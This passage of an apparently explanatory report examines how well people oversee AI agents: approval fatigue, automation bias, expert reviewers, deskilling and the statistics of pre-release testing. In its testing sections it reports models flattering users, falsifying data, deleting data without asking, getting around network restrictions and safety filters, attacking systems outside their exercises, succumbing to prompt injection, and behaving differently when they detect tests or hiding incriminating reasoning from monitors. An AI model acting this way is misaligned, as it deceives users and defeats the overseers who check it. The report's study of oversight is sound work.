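
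Knowing about the risk didn't seem to make developers more careful either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% said they often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. Wu and colleagues suspected that heavy users might both hear of more incidents and approve more actions, but the gap remained after they adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers working on safety-critical systems also reported more unreviewed approvals than others, for six of the seven types of action. These are self-reports from a sample that doesn't represent developers in general, and they can't show that awareness causes carelessness, but they are evidence against the idea that warnings alone will make operators careful.

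### Do operators become less careful with experience?

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half, and comments per review fell by 22% from the first tenth of a reviewer's history to the last. Over the same months, the approval rate for code written by people in the same projects fell, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

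The researchers think habit explains this better than justified trust, mainly because reviewers commented less as they approved more. But better code would also lead to more approvals and fewer comments, and the study did not measure code quality directly. Approval rose more with a reviewer's experience than with the calendar date, which counts against the idea that new models just wrote better code. But reviewers could also have learned which tasks to give an agent. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), a follow-up using the same data, confirmed the rise in approvals but found that the comments people still wrote were as specific and as varied in vocabulary as before, so reviewers had not obviously stopped thinking.

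Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives a similar picture of operators, but also reports that experienced users interrupt the agent more often. Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by about 750 sessions this rose to more than 40%. Users with around ten sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), and more experienced users in about 9%.

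Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users check each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The company argues that effective oversight depends on being able to intervene when it matters, not on approving every action. This argument has some merit, because an operator who spends less time on routine commands has more time to review the plan and the result. Users reject 39% of plans, which suggests that some of them do use the time this way.

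The rise in interruptions from 5% to 9% is weaker support than it first appears, because some of it may be the same objections made at a different moment. A new user who dislikes an action can refuse it at the prompt, but someone who approves actions automatically can only interrupt. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* gives a more sceptical interpretation of the data, in which users grant agents much more freedom without intervening much more often.

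The reasons for interrupting matter more than the number of interruptions. Among the common reasons listed in the study, the largest was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions). Another 17% came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. The other listed reasons were that users had enough help, wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task. The list has no separate category for preventing harm, although some corrections may have prevented it. Developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues gave similar answers, with 65% intervening because the agent had misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction, and only 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

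An interruption can also come too late. An operator who notices an agent writing the wrong function can stop it a minute later and lose only that minute, but an agent about to delete a database has to be stopped before it starts. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions its models take through its public programming interface are irreversible, so stepping in afterwards will usually be good enough. It doesn't work for the irreversible actions, where an approval prompt would have been most useful.

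Wu and colleagues found no sign that experienced users make up for automatic approval by reviewing the remaining prompts more closely or setting up more safeguards. Developers who gave agents more autonomy tended to approve more actions without close review, and they were no more likely to use safeguards such as restricted access. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) drew a similar conclusion from interviews with software practitioners about permission decisions. Repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep working, and doesn't necessarily mean that trust has grown.

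Experienced operators therefore probably become better at keeping an agent on task, but there is little evidence that they become better at catching dangerous actions, and some evidence that they look for them less. Researchers could test this directly by planting harmless imitations of dangerous actions in the sessions of experienced users who approve the agent's actions automatically, and counting how many the users interrupt in time.

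### Why people miss rare dangers

During the Second World War, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth investigated why radar operators missed signals towards the end of a watch. *The Breakdown of Vigilance During Prolonged Visual Search* (1948) describes an experiment in which people watched a pointer move around a blank dial, one step per second. They were told to press a key whenever it made a double step, which happened about 12 times each half-hour. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half-hour and about 26% in the second, after which the rate changed little.

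Mackworth's result shows that performance can drop quickly even when people know exactly what to look for. Skinner and Giesbrecht's criticism implies that such a drop doesn't necessarily mean lower sensitivity, and the same is true of Anthropic's late-session figure.

Operators also miss dangerous actions because such actions are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one in 100 did. The tools were equally visible in both cases, but people who rarely find anything stop searching sooner and answer "no" more readily.

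Fleck and Mitroff (2007) questioned how many of these misses came from failing to see the target. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, they let people take back their last answer, and most of the extra misses disappeared. The volunteers had often fallen into a rhythm of pressing "no" and noticed the target a moment too late. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) then found that in more difficult luggage searches people still missed many rare targets even when they could correct themselves. Both explanations are plausible for permission prompts. A chance to undo an approval would help operators who approve before they have finished reading, but not those who would fail to recognise the danger however long they looked.

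The effect also occurs in people trained for the task. When Wolfe and other researchers tested newly trained airport screeners in 2013, the screeners missed more targets when targets were rare.

Neither rarity nor a long watch seems enough to explain a miss rate of 86%. The people in these experiments had one job and knew what they were looking for, whereas Anthropic's testers were trying to finish a coding task while a machine waited for them to agree to an action it had proposed. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, emphasise that the user of an agent must pursue their own goal while judging whether each step is accurate and safe.

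Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999) tested how a machine's advice affects people's decisions. The researchers gave 80 students a simplified flight simulator with several tasks, including watching a set of gauges. Half the students also had an automated aid that told them when something needed a response. The researchers told these students that the aid was very reliable but not perfect, and that the gauges were always right.

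On six occasions, the automated aid failed to alert students to a problem. Students who had the aid responded correctly about 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. On six others, the aid made a recommendation that the gauges contradicted, and students followed it about 65% of the time. These are the two forms of automation bias, in which people overlook a problem because the machine didn't flag it, or do the wrong thing because the machine recommended it.

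A permission prompt encourages the second error in particular, because the agent has chosen the command and nearly all its earlier commands have been fine. The operator may also have less to check the command against than the students, who had accurate gauges on the same screen.

Operators may fail to stop a dangerous action even when they are looking straight at it. Researchers at Volvo Cars put 76 drivers on a test track in a car that steered and braked by itself for about half an hour without trouble, then failed to respond to a stationary car or rubbish bag in its path. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports that 21 drivers, or 28%, hit the object although they had their eyes on it. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but neither these nor instructions about the system's limits prevented the crashes.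 The drivers saw the object but expected the car to deal with it, so a monitor that checks where a person is looking would not have flagged them. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* cites the experiment as an example of people trusting machines despite warnings.

### Confident and wrong

In a laboratory study, *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each complete six Python programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in a third of the tasks, had a fault that made the visible checks fail in another third, and passed the checks but broke one of the task's requirements in the rest. The researchers had warned all participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

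Participants found and fixed 28 of these 71 silent faults, or 39%. That is much higher than the 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment, but the two figures measure different things. Participants in this study checked finished code against a written list of requirements, and they could take their time. Those who found a fault spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who missed it.

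In 79% of the cases where participants missed a fault, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings were almost as high when they were wrong as when they were right. An organisation therefore can't identify weak operators by asking how sure they are, and operators who feel sure have no reason to slow down.

A visible failure may restore operators' attention, though perhaps only briefly. When a silent fault came immediately after a task with failed checks, participants caught 12 of 24. When one correct task came in between, they caught 1 of 11. The second group contained only six people, and over the whole study participants did equally well whether the silent fault came before or after a visible one, so the difference needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. If it holds, operators of an agent that is usually right would stay suspicious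 only briefly after each mistake.

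## Does expertise make the judgement reliable?

Experiments in radiology partly support having experts do the checking. Experienced doctors resist bad advice better than beginners do, but they still accept a good deal of it. Someone who has done the work for years might also notice that a machine is wrong sooner than the people in the studies above, since Anthropic's testers were busy with a coding task and the students in the flight simulator were not pilots.

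### Radiologists and wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating that helps doctors decide what to do next. Beside each scan they saw a category that they believed an AI system had suggested, although the researchers had simulated the system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

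The least experienced group had been reading mammograms for an average of five months, according to Diagnostic Imaging. The most experienced group averaged more than 15 years of experience, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, the radiological society that published the study.

| Radiologists | Correct rating when the suggestion was right | Correct rating when the suggestion was wrong |
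|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the tool's suggestion was right, the three groups' accuracy differed by at most three percentage points. A hospital that measured its radiologists' accuracy while the tool was working well would therefore not have learned which of them could catch the tool's mistakes.

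When the suggestion was wrong, the very experienced readers gave the correct rating more than twice as often as the beginners, but they were still wrong more than half the time. The beginners departed from about 20% of right suggestions and corrected about 20% of wrong ones, so their corrections don't show that they could tell good advice from bad. The very experienced readers departed from 18% of right suggestions and corrected 46% of wrong ones, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.8. These figures somewhat understate how well all three groups noticed wrong suggestions, because a reader who rejected a wrong category but chose another wrong one doesn't count as having caught the error.

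The simulated AI was right on 28 of the 40 test scans, so a reader who accepted every suggestion would have been right 70% of the time. At the rates in the table, only the very experienced readers would have done as well, with about 71% right, compared with about 64% for the moderately experienced and 62% for the inexperienced.

The experiment's top group had only five people, and the figures don't show how any of the readers would have done without a suggestion. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* cautions against applying the percentages directly to hospitals, partly because the experiment didn't use a real tool. A hospital would probably not keep a tool that was wrong 30% of the time. With a better tool, errors would be rarer, and the research on visual search suggests that people are more likely to miss things they rarely see.

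Experts did better in a smaller experiment. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at 20 brain scans with and without an AI tool that marked possible aneurysms (bulges in a blood vessel) but sometimes marked harmless features. Inexperienced readers rated the scans it marked wrongly as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the tool, but in only 7 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19.

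The type of error may explain the difference. A false mark points to a particular spot, so an experienced reader can inspect that spot and dismiss the mark. A wrong BI-RADS category applies to the whole scan and may be only one step away from the right one, so the reader has less evidence that it is wrong. The difference could also be due to chance, because both experiments had so few readers.

### Better than the AI, or only experienced?

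*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments across many tasks, published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone and how well they did together. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, much as an operator does.

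On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. When people were better than the AI, the pair did 0.46 standard deviations better than either alone, but when the AI was better, the pair did 0.54 worse than the AI alone.

Two tasks from a single experiment illustrate this. The AI was equally accurate in both, and the participants came from the same pool:

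| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust themselves over the machine. That decision is hard for people who are less skilled. For example, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake or genuine with 55% accuracy, barely better than chance. There are only two possible answers, so when a person and the AI disagree, exactly one of them is right. If their errors were independent, the AI would be right in about 69% of the disagreements. People could do better than the AI only by identifying cases among the other 31%.

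How well the pair does therefore depends on whether the overseer is better than this particular AI at this particular task, and years of experience are only a rough guide to that. A radiologist who improves on the results of a mediocre tool may worsen those of its successor without having become less skilled. In the 2024 analysis, the type of participant made no significant difference to how the pair compared with the better of the human or the AI working alone, but the type of task did. Pairs did worse by this measure when they had to choose between set options, as an overseer does when approving or refusing an action, and tended to do better when they produced something open-ended, such as a text.

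These results mostly concern average performance, so they are a weaker argument against human oversight than they may seem. An overseer's main job is to prevent the worst errors. Suppose a hospital's AI gets 980 of 1,000 cases right, and two of its 20 errors would be fatal. A reviewer who corrects those two and spoils ten right answers lowers accuracy from 98% to 97.2%, but most hospitals would still want her. Vaccaro and colleagues make the same point about radiology and bail decisions, where including people may be worthwhile if they reduce rare but very harmful errors, though their data can't show whether people do.

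Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, the same researchers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, the kind that writes text and code or makes images. They drew on 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but again did worse, by 0.35, than whichever was better on its own, the people or the AI.

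The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few researchers tested the AI on its own. AI agents also searched for the papers, read them and extracted the data, and the human authors checked only 30 papers at each stage. The experiments vary widely and include outcomes such as speed and creative quality, which have little to do with catching errors. Human-AI pairs did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although Vaccaro and colleagues warn that other features of those experiments might explain this. An expert may therefore be more useful doing the part that the AI does badly than giving a second opinion on everything.

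### Skills that weaken without practice

Even an overseer who starts out better than the AI may not stay better. Bainbridge pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation erodes the skills it still depends on. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise the argument, the more a system can do by itself, the more its operator's skills and grasp of the situation decline, which leaves the operator least prepared when intervention matters most. This loss of skill, usually called deskilling, is a particular problem for oversight because the reviewer needs the unused skill to notice the machine's mistakes.

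The best-known medical evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can turn into cancer. A common measure of a doctor's skill is the detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that in late 2021 introduced an AI tool for spotting growths. The clinics used the tool only on some days, so the doctors still did some examinations unaided. The researchers compared unaided examinations from the three months before the tool arrived with those from the three months after.

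The detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 patients) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it, but its size is uncertain. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had 27.6 years of experience on average.

The study was observational, so it can't prove that the AI caused the fall. It had no comparison group of doctors who never used the tool, so anything else that changed between autumn and winter could have had the same effect. The patients' median age also fell from 62 to 59, which should lower the detection rate, and the share of men rose from 38% to 45%, which should raise it. The drop remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but they could not adjust for things they had not measured, such as how tired or rushed the doctors were. The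 number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change, so the doctors may have missed mainly the less dangerous growths. Budzyń and two of his co-authors later wrote that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses, and called for trials to establish whether the effect is real.

One such trial has since found no deskilling. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before using AI, 26.7% while using it and 27.2% afterwards.

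This weakens the case for deskilling but doesn't rule it out. The margin of error is wide enough to include a fall of about five points among the experienced doctors, nearly as large as the Polish one. The Norwegian measure also leaves out growths under 5 mm, which are presumably the easiest to miss. And the tool did not raise the experienced doctors' detection rate, so perhaps they never relied on it enough to lose any skill.

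The seven less experienced doctors did benefit from the tool, finding growths in 39.5% of patients with it, up from 31.9%. After it was gone, they found growths in 36.3% of patients, but this was barely better than at the start once Pedersen and colleagues had allowed for differences between the doctors, some of whom did few examinations in that phase. The AI had helped them find growths without teaching them to do so by themselves. Mitchell and colleagues worry that future overseers who learn a task with AI may never acquire the skill they need to supervise it.

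If the Polish effect is real, it may not be a loss of skill, since three months is a short time to forget what one has practised for decades. In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may have moved their attention to work the tool doesn't do, such as making sure they view the whole bowel lining. They consider this harmless as long as hospitals preserve the abilities doctors need when the AI is absent or misleading. Another letter, printed alongside theirs, cites an eye-tracking experiment in which doctors' eyes travelled less far over the image when AI was helping, as if the doctors were waiting for it to mark something.

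Doctors who have fallen into a habit of waiting for the tool might recover quickly by regularly working with it off, whereas doctors who have lost a skill would need retraining. During ordinary work with the tool on, though, both would overlook a growth that it failed to mark.

### Work that the reviewer can't check

In all of these studies, the reviewer could in principle find the right answer unaided. The growth is visible on the screen, and a good enough radiologist can rate the mammogram correctly. Oversight becomes harder when the reviewer could not have produced the AI system's work, or could reproduce it only with weeks of effort. For example, a manager may have to approve a long statistical analysis, or a programmer may have to approve a large change to software that nobody in the company fully understands.

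Mitchell and colleagues report that experts are especially likely to rely too heavily on AI when the work is slightly outside their field. They give the example of an experienced developer who uses an agent to write code in an unfamiliar programming language. Such a developer knows enough to feel competent but may not know which mistakes are typical of that language.

Reviewers who can't check the work itself look for signs of quality instead. In the studies that Mitchell and colleagues bring together, some people take a chatbot's fluency as a sign of accuracy, and others are reassured by citations. Experienced developers assume that code is correct if it passes its tests, or that an agent will follow its plan.

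These shortcuts are reasonable when the sign is much more common in good work than in bad. Among human authors, a clear and well-referenced report usually takes some knowledge to write. A language model can write just as smoothly when it is wrong. The table gives an invented example in which 10% of an AI system's outputs are faulty:

| What the reviewer sees | Share of sound outputs that have it | Share of faulty outputs that have it | Chance that an output with it is faulty |
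|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent prose | 99% | 99% | 10% |
| Passes a weak set of tests | 95% | 60% | 6.6% |
| Passes a thorough set of tests | 95% | 10% | 1.2% |

A reviewer can't identify faulty outputs by their fluency, because they are as fluent as sound ones. A weak set of tests reduces the risk by about a third and a thorough set by almost nine-tenths, but both produce the same reassuring message on the screen. The reviewer has to know what the tests cover to judge whether to trust that message. Citations have a similar weakness, because a reference may be invented, or the source may be real but not contain the claim. The reviewer has to look up the source to check.

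The evidence that people miss errors when they rely on signs of quality is strongest for passing tests. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants missed most of the faults in code that passed its visible checks, even though they had a list of requirements to compare it with. Reviewers of more difficult work often lack such a list. The research on fluency and citations that Mitchell and colleagues cite shows that people use these signs, but not how many errors they miss as a result.

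Training may make the signs reviewers rely on less informative over time. Developers use people's approval to train AI models and to judge how well agents perform. Mitchell and colleagues argue that if tired reviewers approve whatever reads well, training can favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, whether or not the work behind them is sound. They infer this risk from how developers train models and have not measured it.

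Some work is hard to do but easy to check. Anyone can test a proposed solution to an equation by putting the numbers back in, and a programmer can run a new sorting program on a list and see whether the result is in order. Expertise still helps, because an expert is more likely to know which check would expose a fault. For work that has no easy check, researchers have proposed having other AI systems criticise it or debate its merits in front of the reviewer.

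### Knowing the task and knowing the AI

The experts in these studies knew their own field, but not necessarily how the AI fails. A radiologist who has been trained to know where tired colleagues overlook a bleed may still not know that her hospital's tool does badly on images from one make of scanner, particularly if those images look normal to her.

Using an AI system a lot doesn't necessarily teach this either. The first ten suggestions the AI gave radiologists in the mammography experiment were all correct, so they had no early experience of its mistakes. Users of a good tool likewise see almost no mistakes for months at a time.

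There is some evidence that telling people about an AI system's failures helps. In the 2023 study that the bird and hotel-review tasks came from, Cabrera, Perer and Hong told some participants how accurate the AI was on the type of case in front of them, and reported that this can improve the joint result of the person and the AI. In the same year, Kunar and Watson reported that pointing out to people that a computer aid can make mistakes helped them to detect cancers. Budzyń and his co-authors cite that study in their reply to the letters, as a sign that psychological techniques might restore critical thinking.

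Other warnings have failed. The review *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes research on chest X-rays in which clinicians, including experts, followed wrong advice even after the researchers told them the system was unreliable. The Volvo drivers hit obstacles despite instructions about the limits of their car. A likely reason is that a general warning applies equally to every case, so it gives people no reason to doubt any particular one. With a specific warning, such as "This tool often misses small bleeds near the skull", a radiologist would at least know where to look. No study described here directly compares general and specific warnings, so this explanation is a guess.

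Explanations and confidence scores also tell users about the AI, and RSNA lists both as possible safeguards against automation bias. The 2024 meta-analysis found that neither significantly affected how well people and AI performed together. In the 2026 meta-analysis, people gained more from AI that explained its answers, but that analysis was exploratory. An explanation of one answer also doesn't show the reviewer where the system tends to go wrong, and a fluent explanation of a wrong answer may make the reviewer more confident in it.

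Mitchell and colleagues recommend training that teaches overseers which errors to expect and how to tell correct output from output that merely sounds correct. The recommendation is sensible, but they did not test it. The experiments above mostly involved people sorting images or short texts, so we don't know whether such training would help a professional who supervises an AI agent for months. The training would also need regular updating, because a new version of a tool may fail where the old one was reliable. A radiologist can use what she knows about bleeds for her whole career, but she can learn where a new version fails only if the developer or the hospital tests it and tells her the results.

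## What can a test team find out before release?

Before release, a test team can run the same experiment thousands of times and provoke failures on purpose, which an operator can't do. But the team has limited time to find problems that millions of users may run into later.

OpenAI says in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that its methods include automated evaluations, hands-on testing by experts, small trials with users and, for its most advanced models, red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke failures). It wrote the article after withdrawing an update that had made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, flatter users and agree with them too readily (sycophancy). Kumari, in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, reports that Google DeepMind also combines automated tests with red teaming.

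### What each kind of test can reveal

In an automated evaluation, a program gives the model a set of tasks, and another program, often an AI model itself, grades the results. This works well for problems that testers can define in advance, such as whether the model refuses to help with a crime. It also takes little enough effort to repeat for every new version.

Some automated tests now simulate whole working sessions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the report on the model's tests published at its release, describes a large one. An AI investigator probed the model in about 3,200 sessions, using about 1,600 mostly handwritten scenarios, and a second AI model scored its behaviour on several dozen scales. Anthropic warns that the absolute scores are hard to interpret because they depend on the choice of scenarios. The test can show that Opus 5 is less reckless than an earlier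 model, but not how often it will be reckless when customers use it.

Results also depend on the form of the test. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic reports that the model did slightly worse than Opus 5 on single harmful requests, mainly those about illegal drugs. In longer conversations, it did better than Opus 5 on biological weapons but worse on surveillance and influence operations. A team that used only single requests would have missed both changes. According to Kumari, Anthropic argued in a November 2026 paper that single-request tests may not reveal how a model behaves as a conversation develops.

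Hands-on testing has no fixed script, so experts can notice problems that nobody has defined. Some of OpenAI's testers felt that the GPT-4o update was slightly off, although the automated evaluations generally looked good. Specialists can also recognise mistakes that other people would take for competent work. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by thezvi, quotes Anthropic's account of a trial in which specialists used Claude Mythos 5.2 for difficult research tasks. The model tended to cite literature that was only superficially relevant and to overrate the novelty of small variations on existing work. A reader from outside the field would probably have missed both problems. However, experts can try only a limited number of tasks, and their impressions are hard to compare between models.

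Red teaming shows what a model can be made to do. For example, red teamers found that GPT-4o's speech mode sometimes imitated the user's voice. But red teamers look for the worst cases, so their success rate doesn't show how often ordinary users will see a failure. In *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI gives a similar warning about its hardest automated tests, which it built around cases that earlier models had handled badly.

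A small trial with users, by contrast, has the advantage that real people bring their own tasks. In an A/B test, a company gives some users the new model and compares their ratings and behaviour with those of other users. This can reveal that a model is annoying or unhelpful, but it is much less likely to reveal a fault that users enjoy. The people who tried the GPT-4o update seemed to like it, and OpenAI later concluded that its measurements from the trial had not been detailed enough to show the sycophancy.

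Developers also let their own staff and selected customers use a model before release. Both groups complained that Claude Opus 5 made overconfident claims, but serious misbehaviour was not a major theme in either group's feedback. Anthropic reports that automated monitoring of internal use found attempts to get around network restrictions or safety filters in fewer than 0.01% of the model's responses. Someone using the model for their own work is unlikely to come across anything so rare, and may overlook it in the middle of a long task.

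### The arithmetic of rare failures

Suppose that a model fails once in every 10,000 uses and the test team runs 1,000 tests. The chance that the team sees at least one failure is

1 − (1 − pr)ⁿ

where p is the failure rate, r is the chance that a tester recognises a failure when it happens, and n is the number of tests. Each test exposes a failure with probability pr, so the chance that it exposes nothing is 1 − pr. If the tests are independent, the chance that all n expose nothing is (1 − pr)ⁿ, and subtracting this from 1 gives the formula.

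If a model fails once in every 10,000 uses on average, a team that runs 1,000 tests and recognises every failure has a 9.5% chance of seeing the problem. If testers recognise only half the failures, the chance falls to 4.9%. In both cases, the team will most likely find nothing. If people then use the model ten million times, it will fail about 1,000 times.

Statisticians use the "rule of three" to estimate how high the failure rate could be when testing finds no failures. If there are no failures in n tests, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. This limit is the failure rate p at which all n tests would pass only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

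| Number of tests | Chance of seeing a 1-in-10,000 failure (r = 1) | The same chance (r = 0.5) | Upper limit on the failure rate after a clean result (r = 1) | Failures this limit would allow in ten million uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 4.9% | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 39% | 0.03% | 3,000 |
| 30,000 | 95% | 78% | 0.01% | 1,000 |
| 100,000 | More than 99.9% | 99.3% | 0.003% | 300 |

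If testers recognise only half of all failures, the limits in the last two columns double.

As models improve and misbehave less often, the same number of tests is more likely to miss the misbehaviour that remains. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, gave OpenAI's models a simulated research task and counted how often they falsified data. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol falsified data in 36 of 100 runs, while the newer GPT-6 Astra did so in 17 of 10,000. At that rate, a test of Astra with only 100 runs would have had an 84% chance of finding no falsification.

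OpenAI also ran a much larger test on 54,218 tasks that its staff had previously given to Codex, its coding agent. Astra and Sol each continued the work from the same point in a simulated environment, and an AI monitor graded the severity of their behaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 means the model did something a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. The monitor flagged 34 of Astra's tasks at this level and 73 of Sol's.

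Neither model received a level 4 flag, which OpenAI reserves for behaviour that is part of a broader harmful plan. By the rule of three, the rate of such flags on tasks of this kind is below about 1 in 18,000. This is a strong result for a pre-release test, but a rate at that limit would still mean about 550 cases in ten million tasks, or twice as many if the monitor flagged only half of them.

The comparison between 34 and 73 also depends on r. The monitor relied on the models' chain of thought, and OpenAI found that Astra's was less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information, so Astra may have had fewer flags partly because the monitor missed more of its failures. For this to explain the whole difference, the monitor would have to recognise Astra's failures slightly less than half as often as Sol's. That is a large drop, and Astra also did better in tests that counted unwanted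 outcomes such as unauthorised purchases, so at least some of the improvement is probably real.

AI models now review much of the output in large tests because people can't read it all. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic generated tens of thousands of test transcripts and had AI tools summarise about 1.5 million episodes from the model's training. Human experts read hundreds of transcripts. In such a test n is very large, but r depends mainly on how well the AI graders recognise failures and on whether people check what they flag.

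*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that could warn a test team about failures too rare to turn up in its own tests. Some prompts are much more likely than others to produce a harmful response. The researchers estimated this probability for each prompt in a sample and found that the highest probability rises predictably as the sample grows. They used this trend to forecast failures for up to 1,000 times as many prompts as they had tested. A team still has to choose which behaviour to measure, and a forecast can fail if users' prompts differ from those in the sample.

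### When tests don't resemble use

The rule of three assumes that the tests are a random sample of the situations in which people will use the model. In practice, the test team chooses the tests, and failures may be concentrated in situations it left out.

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as a web page, to make the agent do something its user did not ask for. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 against prompt injections as an agent operating a computer in 14 scenarios, with 200 attacks in each. With extended thinking on and extra safeguards off, about 15 of the 2,800 attacks (0.54%) succeeded, all in the same scenario.

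If the team had left out that scenario, it would have seen no successes in 2,600 attacks. Using the rule of three, it would then have put the success rate below 0.12%, less than a quarter of the rate across all 14 scenarios. The 200 attempts in one scenario are not independent tests of the model, so a team usually learns more by adding scenarios than by repeating old ones.

The wording of a task can matter just as much. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated environment. When the instructions didn't mention internet access, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. When they ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Real users often give unclear instructions, and a team that tested only the clearer wording would have estimated a rate 30 times lower.

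Replaying real tasks, as OpenAI did, makes test situations more realistic. To check this, OpenAI showed another AI model pairs of sessions, one real and one simulated with Astra, and asked it to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 42.6% of the time, not far from the 50% expected from guessing. But the tasks came from OpenAI's own staff, who probably use Codex differently from the public. OpenAI considers the results more useful for judging risk inside the company than for predicting how safe the tested model will be with customers.

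Models also sometimes detect that they are being tested and behave differently, so a clean result may show only how a model behaves when it detects a test.

Evidence from outside the planned tests can change a developer's view of a model. In July 2026, Anthropic rated the overall risk from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) as very low. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, it raised the rating to low, saying that recent disclosures of incidents during cybersecurity evaluations had made the company less certain.

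### Why testers find what they look for

Whoever builds an automated test has to decide what counts as a failure. OpenAI's staff had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of the evaluations they used to approve releases measured it. OpenAI writes that in the hands-on tests, some experts were more concerned about changes in the model's tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes that had each looked beneficial may have combined to cause the problem. Testing each change separately would not have revealed such a combined effect.

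For a problem that testers aren't looking for, r can be close to zero. Suppose a fault appears in one use out of 100, but testers recognise it only one time in 100. The product pr is then 1/10,000, so 1,000 tests again have only a 9.5% chance of exposing it. Testers can miss a common but unfamiliar fault as easily as a very rare one that is obvious when it happens. Sycophancy seems to have been a common fault of this kind, because within two days of completing the release, OpenAI could clearly see that the model was misbehaving.

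Developers often add a test after something goes wrong. OpenAI added sycophancy to its release evaluations after withdrawing the GPT-4o update. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, it built a test to see whether a model working on an extremely difficult hacking problem would attack systems outside its task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, and Astra did so in none. This is good evidence that Astra is less likely to repeat a known failure, but much weaker evidence about failures nobody has seen yet. Six days after publishing the system card, OpenAI added a warning that observing no failures in such tests does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

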